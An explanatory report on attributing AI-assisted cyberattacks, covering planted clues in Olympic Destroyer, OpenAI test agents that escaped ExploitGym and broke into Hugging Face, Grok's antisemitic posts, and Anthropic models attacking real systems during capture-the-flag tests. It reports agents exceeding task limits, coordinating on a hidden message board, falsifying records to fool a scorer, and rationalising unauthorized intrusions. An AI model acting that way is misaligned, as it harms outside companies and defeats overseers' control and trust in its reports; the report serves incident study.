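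The value of the agreement with public reporting depends on how Anthropic reached its conclusion. If it identified Russian intelligence from its own records and then found that others agreed, the two inquiries support each other. If it recognized the group from malware or servers that others had already attributed, it inherited any mistake they had made. The phrase "consistent with" could describe either case. The companies saw some of the same things, because Microsoft had described the hotel WiFi method in July 2026.

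Anthropic did not need to settle this before acting. Stealing mailboxes breaks its rules whichever government, if any, receives them.

### From technical traces to a government

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) offers a way to record what investigators know and what they still lack. It treats each step of an intrusion as an event in which an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. Investigators start with whichever of these four corners they know and follow its connections. For example, malware on a victim's computer may contact a server, whose records may reveal more victims.

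Caltagirone and colleagues expect most of the details to be unknown at first, and investigators can use the gaps to decide what to look for. In the fake-review case, the victim is the shop, the capability is a model that writes reviews, and the infrastructure is thirty accounts, a card and some VPNs, but the adversary is unknown.

The name on an account may not identify the attacker. GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) in Anthropic's report, used software that switched between stolen API keys and mixed the hacker's requests with those of the keys' rightful owners. An investigator who named one of those owners as the attacker would be accusing a victim. The developer can safely disable a stolen key at once, but it needs much more evidence before it accuses the customer.

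Each corner of the diamond also gets a confidence value, which Caltagirone and colleagues deliberately left for each team to define. Rid and Buchanan object that the model's mathematics may suggest more precision than it has. This is a fair criticism of the confidence values, since two teams that both write "0.8" may mean different things, but the four corners are useful without any numbers.

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers. Technical analysts establish how an intrusion worked. Operational analysts combine that with other information to work out what kind of operation it was. At the strategic level, senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from each layer to the next, because logs provide less direct evidence for the later questions.

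Suppose a developer is 95% sure that some accounts belong to one campaign. If they do, the developer is 80% sure that the operators were in a particular country. If that is also true, it is 60% sure that the country's government gave the orders. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 46%.

Other kinds of evidence can reduce this uncertainty. When American investigators looked into Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into government networks that came to light in 1998, they added intercepted communications and human sources to the technical data. They also checked old aerial or satellite images of suspected buildings for new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

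Rid and Buchanan concluded that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. AI developers can now read the instructions that operators give to a model, which earlier investigators could not do. These instructions can reveal a plan in detail, but they don't establish who is behind the operation if the operator never mentions an employer.

### Planted clues

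Malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, so visitors could not print their tickets, and the WiFi failed for reporters at the opening ceremony. Researchers soon found clues that pointed to several possible culprits.

In February 2018, Cisco's security research group, Talos, reviewed clues to who had written a piece of malware. The malware looked for a file whose name resembled one used by Lazarus, a group widely linked to North Korea. It also erased large files in the same unusual way as Lazarus, by overwriting only the beginning. About 18.5% of its code matched a tool used by APT3, a Chinese group, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, a program anyone can download. Another function had previously appeared only in malware from APT10, a second Chinese group.

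Talos concluded that the evidence was too contradictory for a clear attribution. It pointed out that published reports had already described the clues pointing to Lazarus, so anybody could have imitated them. It also warned that a false accusation helps the real attacker stay hidden.

Talos did not discuss the best clue against Lazarus. Microsoft's programming tools write a hidden record into most programs they build, listing the tools used. Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, reported that the record in Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component was identical to one from a Lazarus program. Identical records normally suggest that the same people built both programs.

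Kaspersky's researchers then compared the record with the program. According to the record, the attackers had used Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist when those tools came out, and its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. The researchers concluded that somebody had deliberately copied the record from a Lazarus program.

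The researchers also found a later copy of the malware with a genuine record. If its timestamp is correct, the attackers built this copy at 10:42 on February 9, less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. The copy also lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting computers down. The researchers thought the attackers had been in a hurry and had forgotten to forge the record.

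The matching record was consistent with both Lazarus and someone framing Lazarus until somebody checked it against the program. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* suggests noting beside each piece of evidence how easily someone could have faked it. Of the evidence an AI developer might have, a prompt's language and a user's claim about their employer would be among the easiest to fake. A long history of payments, or months of work that other companies can match to real events, would be much harder to fake.

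The researchers had found the matching record on February 13 but held back because it "seemed too good to be true". In another Securelist post, they said they chose to work calmly instead of jumping to conclusions. In March, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called the attribution an open question. It noted that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had also used, but this was also a weak clue because those businesses had other customers.

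Governments named a culprit more than two and a half years after the Olympic Destroyer attack. In October 2020, a U.S. grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). Their alleged aims included disrupting the Games. *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, from the NATO-accredited research center CCDCOE, cites a British announcement from the same month that also blamed Russia. An indictment is only an accusation, but a company that had blamed North Korea in the first week would have had to explain why its conclusion differed from that of both governments.

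### Does sophistication still show who is behind an operation?

Investigators have long used an attacker's skill as a clue to their identity, assuming that only a government could afford the best hackers. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because AI gives individuals abilities that used to require a skilled team.

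An attack that exploits a previously undocumented weakness may be the work of one person. Anthropic attributes the GTG-50029 campaign to a single hacker, who used Claude to exploit such a weakness in WordPress, the website software, against at least four sites. The same hacker took about 140,000 records, including users' political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The number of victims has also become a poor guide to the size of a team. GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days by repeating one method with small changes.

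GTG-10007 is harder to interpret. Anthropic describes it as an espionage operation by Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates. In a single month, one of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker). This is strong evidence that such work no longer requires a team of experienced professionals, but it doesn't show whether the students had a sponsor.

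Other details of that case are mixed evidence of state involvement. One student had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking. The group gathered foreign military documents, which would interest a government. Yet Anthropic says that the group's hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China, a strange choice for a foreign intelligence service. The same case study says that the group retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. An investigator who inferred state involvement from the group's skill, or ruled it out because the members were students, would be guessing.

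Anthropic's claim therefore seems right about technical skill, though a selection of notable cases can't show how much weaker skill has become as evidence of a state operation. Suppose half of state operations once reached a certain level of skill, compared with one in fifty lone attackers. Seeing that level of skill would have made the odds of a state operation 25 times higher. If a quarter of lone attackers now reach the same level, seeing it only doubles the odds.

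Some kinds of sophistication are harder to get from a model. Rid and Buchanan use the example of Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It exploited four or five zero-days, which an AI system might now help an individual find. But its makers also needed hard-to-get details of the plant's equipment and centrifuges of the same type to test the attack on. If an attack required secret information and scarce equipment, that still narrows the list of suspects.

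AI weakens several of the other clues that Rid and Buchanan describe. They associated frequent typing errors in commands with less skilled operators, but a model can write the commands. They also used working hours to locate attackers, but some of GTG-10007's agents kept working while their owners were away. Investigators can look instead at when a person gave or corrected instructions, although an operator can fake those times too.

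The purpose of an operation is a better clue to who ran it than its technical quality. An attacker who steals passenger records and demands a ransom probably wants money. One who suppresses read receipts so that a Ukrainian official won't notice a hijacked WhatsApp account probably wants to keep reading the messages. Purpose narrows the list of suspects but doesn't identify an organization, because several governments may want the same secrets and criminals can sell what they steal to any of them.

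Attackers' mistakes can also help identify them. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran a large automated system for stealing passwords, yet exposed the address of one of its servers and several access codes for its Telegram bots. Such mistakes can lead investigators to a hosting bill or a real name, provided they first check, as Kaspersky did, whether someone planted the evidence.

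## How did the Hugging Face attacker turn out to be OpenAI's own models?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it during an internal test. Investigators who look for an operator's employer or government usually assume that a person gave the orders.

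### What Hugging Face knew on July 16

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that began with a malicious dataset and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. The intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had reported the incident to law enforcement.

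Hugging Face recorded thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated temporary computers) and concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the intrusion from start to finish. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes the company's later explanation that such agents can test more routes than a person and replace failed routes faster. The system appeared to be based on a tool for security research, but Hugging Face did not know which language model it used.

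Hugging Face assumed that somebody had aimed the agents at it. The company wrote of "the attacker's agents" and considered whether the model was a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Either would mean an outsider wanted to break in. Hugging Face did not mention a third possibility, that a developer was running its own model with the safeguards reduced. Heuer's warning that people rarely think of every explanation applies here, although nobody had documented a similar case that would have suggested this one.

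Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the phrase about the attacker's agents on July 20 and described a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. The disclosure had not identified a criminal gang or government behind the agents, though a reader could easily picture one. The report to law enforcement did not imply one either, because victims can report a break-in without a suspect.

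After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. The July 16 post did not mention this suspicion. An outsider who had jailbroken a laboratory's best public model could also have run an agent this sophisticated, so its sophistication was a reasonable lead but weak evidence of who was responsible.

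### Why hosted models would not read the evidence

Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. It had AI agents read the log, build a timeline, extract indicators of compromise, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which had to include the intruder's actual commands and code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company and avoided sending evidence to a developer whose model might have been responsible.

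A filter that looks only at content will have trouble telling a defender investigating malicious code from a criminal trying to improve it, because both may send the same text. Providers can instead check who is asking. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which security teams can apply to join.

In late July and August, two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filters at first interfered with their analysis too. OpenAI then gave them access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters, and they called that access crucial.

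GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the intrusion, so the investigators could not rule out that it would mislead them. They found mistakes but no lies. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. Hugging Face used a different model, but anyone who relies on an automatic reconstruction should check samples of it against the raw log.

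The refusals probably slowed Hugging Face down without preventing it from identifying the source. A better model could have summarized the log faster, but it could not have supplied records that only OpenAI had. A company without the hardware to run a large model itself might have lost much more time.

### What the log could not show

Hugging Face's log was strong evidence of what the agents had done on its servers, in what order and with which credentials, but much weaker evidence of where they came from, because they had worked through other companies' services. One of these was an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing company, so tracing the traffic back to it would have led only to another victim.

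The investigation had found one direct lead, the network name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face told OpenAI about it on July 20, but OpenAI's account does not give the date Hugging Face found it. The attack could have come from OpenAI, or an outsider could have broken into OpenAI first or planted the name to mislead investigators. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face learned the source only that week.

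The log also couldn't show what instructions the agents had received, because their prompts and written reasoning were in OpenAI's records.

### What OpenAI noticed

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet, but the agents found ways to communicate and to leave the test environment.

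OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives the dates on which its staff noticed something wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or understand its importance |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the research network | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not have to stop |
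| July 5 | An outage in a shared software service, which agents had taken over | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| July 19 | Unusual activity involving internal accounts | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test, but saw no link to Hugging Face |
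| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and found the connection |

On June 27, the responders correctly identified the source of the scan but underestimated how serious it was. The report does not give their reasons. A hacking test is likely to produce some scanning, so a scan alone would have been weak evidence of trouble. But the responders had also found agents using the software service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, which is hard to dismiss as normal for agents that are supposed to be isolated. The FCC had made the opposite mistake when it treated a rush of ordinary visitors as an attack.

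The leaders in charge of the July 5 incident also did not know the message board existed, although responders had described it on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) rightly calls such events warning signs, but they were signs of agents escaping their restrictions, not of an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists the contact under July 16, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The technical report, published later, puts the contact on the day after the disclosure, so July 17 is the better date. OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim. If the companies had compared technical traces then, they might have found the connection a few days earlier.

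Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the July 19 alert, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended. The tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating this separate one.

### The credentials that connected two investigations

While investigating the July 19 activity, OpenAI found that agents had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account at an outside storage company. On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about replacing the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the name of the OpenAI server.

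The credential match is limited evidence, because an unrelated intruder could also have found the 14 working Hugging Face credentials that agents found in a public dataset. Hugging Face had also begun replacing some credentials as a precaution. OpenAI does not identify the two that matched, although it describes them as credentials that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. It concludes only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident.

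The shared storage account is weaker evidence than a fully independent clue would be, because it held the credentials. Its own login details had also leaked publicly before the agents used them. The server name is better evidence because an unrelated intruder might have found the same leaked passwords but would have had no obvious reason to leave traces of an internal OpenAI server.

Together, the three matches made coincidence very unlikely, but they did not rule out an outsider who had taken over OpenAI's test systems and used them to attack Hugging Face. They also did not show that all contact between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face was part of the same incident. Other agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May during an unrelated task, and OpenAI found no evidence connecting that use to the July intrusion.

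The agents' transcripts, which record their actions and written reasoning, established where the intrusion had come from. METR and Redwood's investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had posted each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, which makes it unlikely that an unknown person was giving orders there.

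The transcripts also contained the agents' original instructions. As far as the investigators could tell, all or nearly all of the agents had started with ExploitGym tasks. Their instructions were to use only the specified weakness, with a warning that any other approach would fail. The instructions did not include breaking into Hugging Face.

Some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions to try to fool the test's automatic scorer. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts. They saw only small, obvious attempts, but could not rule out subtler ones. Hugging Face's log is therefore a valuable check, because it is the target company's own record of the same intrusion.

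In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* provided a further check by recovering more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code from links that had been online since July. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own evidence, though it had not known about this list of links. Some of the code referred to Hugging Face's internal network and some to OpenAI's software service, so evidence connecting the two companies had been public all along. But the researchers already knew OpenAI was responsible, which made the connection much easier to recognize.

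OpenAI had the decisive evidence from the start of the intrusion, but no automatic monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

### Organized without an organizer

About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

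The agents divided the work among themselves. One, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent hundreds of assignments. When it was active, it wrote about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators chose at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. Another agent coordinated much of the attack on Hugging Face. Agents used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another, and some gave up their own test results to gather information for the group.

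The agents started with separate tasks, found the board on their own and began taking orders from one another, so this division of roles is weaker evidence of a directed campaign than it would be in a human group. The agents were also far from fully organized. Some ignored requests to pause and got in the way of others' work, and some refused to take part. The investigators warn that the AI agents they used for analysis may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

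Hugging Face had inferred that a single agent framework ran the campaign. It was right that the activity was automated and coordinated, but nobody had built a system to attack Hugging Face. It also referred to "decoy activity", assuming that some actions were meant to distract. Hundreds of agents were trying similar things, so some apparent decoys may have been failed or duplicated attempts.

### Whose intent?

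An organized attack has to be coordinated, deliberate and hostile. The agents coordinated by sharing plans, and their steps were deliberate. It is harder to say whether they were hostile, because they were trying to pass a test and apparently not trying to harm Hugging Face. But a thief who is after money may not intend to harm the victim either, and Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials regardless of the agents' goal.

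OpenAI's account of the models' aim also changed. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. The METR and Redwood investigators found that the agents seemed more interested in how the scorer worked. Many had already worked out the answers but believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

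Many agents recognized that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that using a leaked credential against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." Another hesitated to harm real systems but continued after a fellow agent posted "GO". A court might treat these notes as evidence of intent if a person had written them. They are good evidence that a model had represented the limits of its task and acted against them, though written reasoning does not always reveal what determined an action. They do not establish whether a model can have intent in the sense the law requires of a person.

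Writers have struggled to name the incident. Willison called it an "accidental cyberattack", which describes the role of OpenAI's staff better than the agents' deliberate steps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls it a "rogue AI attack". "Rogue" conveys the loss of control but may suggest that the agents had abandoned their assignment, when most were still trying to get a passing score on it. OpenAI's technical report uses the clumsy but more exact phrase "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

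The incident looked like an organized attack to Hugging Face, but from OpenAI's side it combined an intrinsic flaw with deployment faults. OpenAI found that during one training run for the research model, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and were sometimes rewarded for it. The test then gave them tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

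In later experiments, OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This suggests that how the models were deployed contributed a great deal, but the METR and Redwood investigators could not test the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their review also stopped at July 13 and did not assess OpenAI's own investigation.

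OpenAI describes the intrusion as "dangerous actions that no human directed", and the published evidence supports this. But the lack of human direction does not settle who was responsible. People at OpenAI made the intrusion possible by training the model to be persistent, running a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and letting the test continue after the June 27 alert.

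## What made developers revise other first explanations?

Hugging Face described its intruder's actions correctly but misjudged who was running the agents until OpenAI came forward. Identifying a different actor changes whom to pursue. In other cases, the people involved stay the same but developers find a different cause, which changes what to repair. Developers also sometimes correct a detail without changing the conclusion, because the conclusion never depended on it.

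### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in replies on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day, xAI founder Elon Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). He offered no evidence that users had provoked the posts or that Grok had been too compliant.

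Some of the posts fit Musk's first explanation, that users had manipulated Grok. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* describes a user who asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with posts that seemed to celebrate children's deaths in the Texas floods. The question was leading, and Grok answered "Adolf Hitler". Musk later blamed "a system prompt regression", meaning a change to Grok's instructions that had broken something. He still said that people had manipulated Grok, but he now said that a fault at xAI had let them do it.

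Late on July 11, xAI published a much more specific account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the code that supplies Grok on X had added old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Staff ran ablations, the kind of line-removal test Anthropic later used on Claude Code, and traced the behavior to three lines. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that together the lines made Grok echo whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

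The later explanation changed the main cause from manipulation to a deployment fault, but it did not absolve users. Hateful threads still supplied the material that Grok echoed, and xAI said it had switched Grok off because abusive use was increasing. If Grok had been too easily manipulated, xAI would have needed to train it to resist provocation. Under the later explanation, deleting the old instructions should have been enough. Engadget also reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without being asked to, which Musk's first remark does not explain.

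xAI's account had rivals. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the posts to a different instruction, which xAI had added to the system prompt over the weekend and removed on Tuesday. It told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. An expert quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought a change in training more likely than a change in the prompt. xAI replied in effect to the training theory by saying that none of its other services had been affected, although those services would not normally read hostile threads on X and so might not have exposed a weakness in the model.

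The ablations are better evidence because they tested the instructions directly. But xAI did not publish how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three lines explain all of the behavior or only most of it. Similar posts from before the code update at 11 p.m. on July 7 would suggest that the update was not the sole cause.

Outsiders could not use Grok's published system prompts to confirm xAI's explanation. xAI had been publishing the prompts since May, but Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in their history. Its absence is consistent with xAI's explanation that faulty code had added the line separately.

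### The "unauthorized modification" and "adversarial prompting"

xAI had started publishing the prompts because of the incident in which Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*, xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, 2025, and that the change had bypassed code review. BetaNews blames an employee, but PC Gamer points out that xAI did not say who was responsible.

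An "unauthorized" change is one made without permission, whether by a saboteur or by a colleague in a hurry. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote in a deleted post, reproduced by Willison, that an employee had changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone because they thought it would help. The Decoder reports that xAI had also blamed a single employee, who had previously worked at OpenAI, for a prompt change in February.

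xAI promised stricter reviews and a monitoring team that would work around the clock. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked what had become of the promised checks, and whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any sign of antisemitism. They asked about an update on July 4, three days before the one xAI blamed. Tests of the July 4 release could have gone perfectly well and still missed instructions that the later update added.

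In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly, calling him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and the greatest person in modern history. Musk said "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* notes that he did not explain how such straightforward questions could be adversarial, and that the praise began around the time of the Grok 4.1 update a few days earlier. xAI did not answer Engadget's questions, and posts containing the praise disappeared from X.

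Asking who is the greatest person in modern history does not require the answer "Elon Musk", although users were certainly competing to get the silliest answer, as they had with Tay, and some may have used tricks that never appeared in the screenshots. *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that Grok's private chatbot gave the opposite answer to the public one, and that xAI had updated the prompts three days earlier. Both facts suggest a fault in how xAI had set up the public version. A known weakness might also have contributed. In July, after users found Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, xAI said it was working on a fix to the model, according to The Decoder (2025).

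None of this rules out manipulation. xAI could have tested Musk's claim by asking both the new and old versions of Grok the same questions about other famous people. If Grok had praised everyone the questions mentioned, leading questions would have been a good explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence published with it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025: an unauthorized prompt change | The time of the change and the fact that it skipped review | Who made it, and why |
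| July 9, 2025: users manipulated Grok | None | Any comparison with ordinary prompts |
| July 11, 2025: a code update added old instructions | The times, the three lines and a description of the tests | The test results |
| November 2025: adversarial prompting | None | The prompts |

### Anthropic's incidents in security tests

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own security tests for similar behavior. Anthropic began the search on July 23, 2026, had found three incidents by the next day, and described them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between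 Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database of customer or other production records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model lost contact with its target, looked for others and broke into a real company's application, but stopped after recognizing that the company was real.

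Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test, so this was mainly a deployment fault, in the terms used for the furniture shop. Anthropic argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was simulated, and that they had done what the exercise asked. It acknowledged that the two kinds of failure were not sharply separate. It also acknowledged that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognizing a real system, and that Mythos 5 had gone further than was ideal.

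Anthropic changed its explanation in stages. On August 31, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two alignment problems alongside the security failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On September 9, Anthropic published a full assessment and withdrew part of the July account. It regretted describing Claude's beliefs so confidently when its only evidence was the model's own statements.

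| Question | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents were there? | Three, the earliest in April | Four, the earliest in January |
| How did the models reach the internet? | Through a misconfigured test environment | The same |
| Why did they attack real systems? | Mainly because they thought the systems were simulated | Biased reasoning and recklessness also contributed |
| Which model caused most concern? | Opus 4.7 was the only one to continue after learning that its target was probably real | Mythos 5, which explained away the evidence |
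| Why did the research model stop? | It recognized a real target, perhaps a sign that newer models behave better | It recognized a real target, but might easily have carried on |
| Did any model pursue a goal of its own? | No evidence of it | No evidence of it, or of coordination or concealment |

### What the new tests added

Anthropic had the transcripts of all three incidents in July, and its new explanation came from experiments on that evidence. In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 followed only 1% of its actions with a clear statement that the system was real.

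Some of that gap is to be expected. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model was only thinking aloud and in 27% of cases had not addressed the matter at all. The original had also been told that it had no internet access, which gave it good reason to read the same clue differently. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each clue is five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds fall to about 20 to 1 after one clue and about 4 to 1 after two. After a third, the real internet is slightly more likely. Mythos 5 could therefore reasonably dismiss the first few clues, but not hundreds of them, unless it thought a single elaborate simulation was producing them all.

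Replays with edited evidence make a stronger case that a false belief was not the main reason for the attack. Anthropic replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, but made the surroundings look more obviously real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, while the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked mainly because it believed the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

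Mythos 5 avoided targets that it knew were real, but a strong suspicion that a target was real was not enough to stop it. When the evidence included an explicit statement that a server was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The July account was therefore more incomplete than false on this point.

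Anthropic also tested reminders that only the systems named in the task were allowed. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. This suggests that the model's own recent activity led it to continue, whatever it believed about the internet. The results also support some of the July account, because a prompt with clear limits might have prevented much of the harm.

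The research model's decision to stop, which had made Anthropic somewhat optimistic in July, turned out to be unusual. In replays from the moment it recognized a real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every ten actions, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

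Opus 4.7 had recognized a real company and assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This result made the model look somewhat better than before, because a model that responds to such clues is easier to correct than one that finds a way around them.

Anthropic also tried to examine the models' internal activity, using tools that translate it into words. The output suggested that Mythos 5 sometimes registered its surroundings as real while writing that they were simulated, but Anthropic calls the results inconclusive because the tools can produce false descriptions. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) is more cautious about all such questions. It separates evidence of what an agent did from evidence of why, and treats "biased reasoning" as a name for a pattern in the record, not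 a trait of the model. The replays support that reading reasonably well, because they show which changes in the evidence alter the model's actions, and investigators can use this without settling what the model believed.

Anthropic could not trace the new cause to a single source in training, though it thinks that leaving out some exercises designed to teach Mythos 5 to accept failure probably contributed. The misconfiguration is still part of the explanation, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated test.

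### Corrections that left the conclusion standing

The day after publishing the September assessment, Anthropic corrected two details in it. PyPI had removed the malicious package in less than an hour rather than about 90 minutes, and the research model had gained access to one neighboring system rather than several. The July account had been closer on both points. The corrections mean that the harm was less extensive than the assessment reported, but they don't affect its finding of biased reasoning, which is based on the replays.

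Anthropic had made a similar correction in November 2025 to its announcement about an espionage group it calls GTG-1002. The company reported that the group had used Claude Code against about thirty organizations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work, and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. A day later, it changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and said it had misstated the attack's speed.

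The corrected rate of several requests per second is perhaps a thousand times lower than the original figure, but it is still faster than a person can type commands. It therefore supports the claim that the attack was heavily automated, though an ordinary script can also work at that speed. It is not evidence of who sponsored the group.

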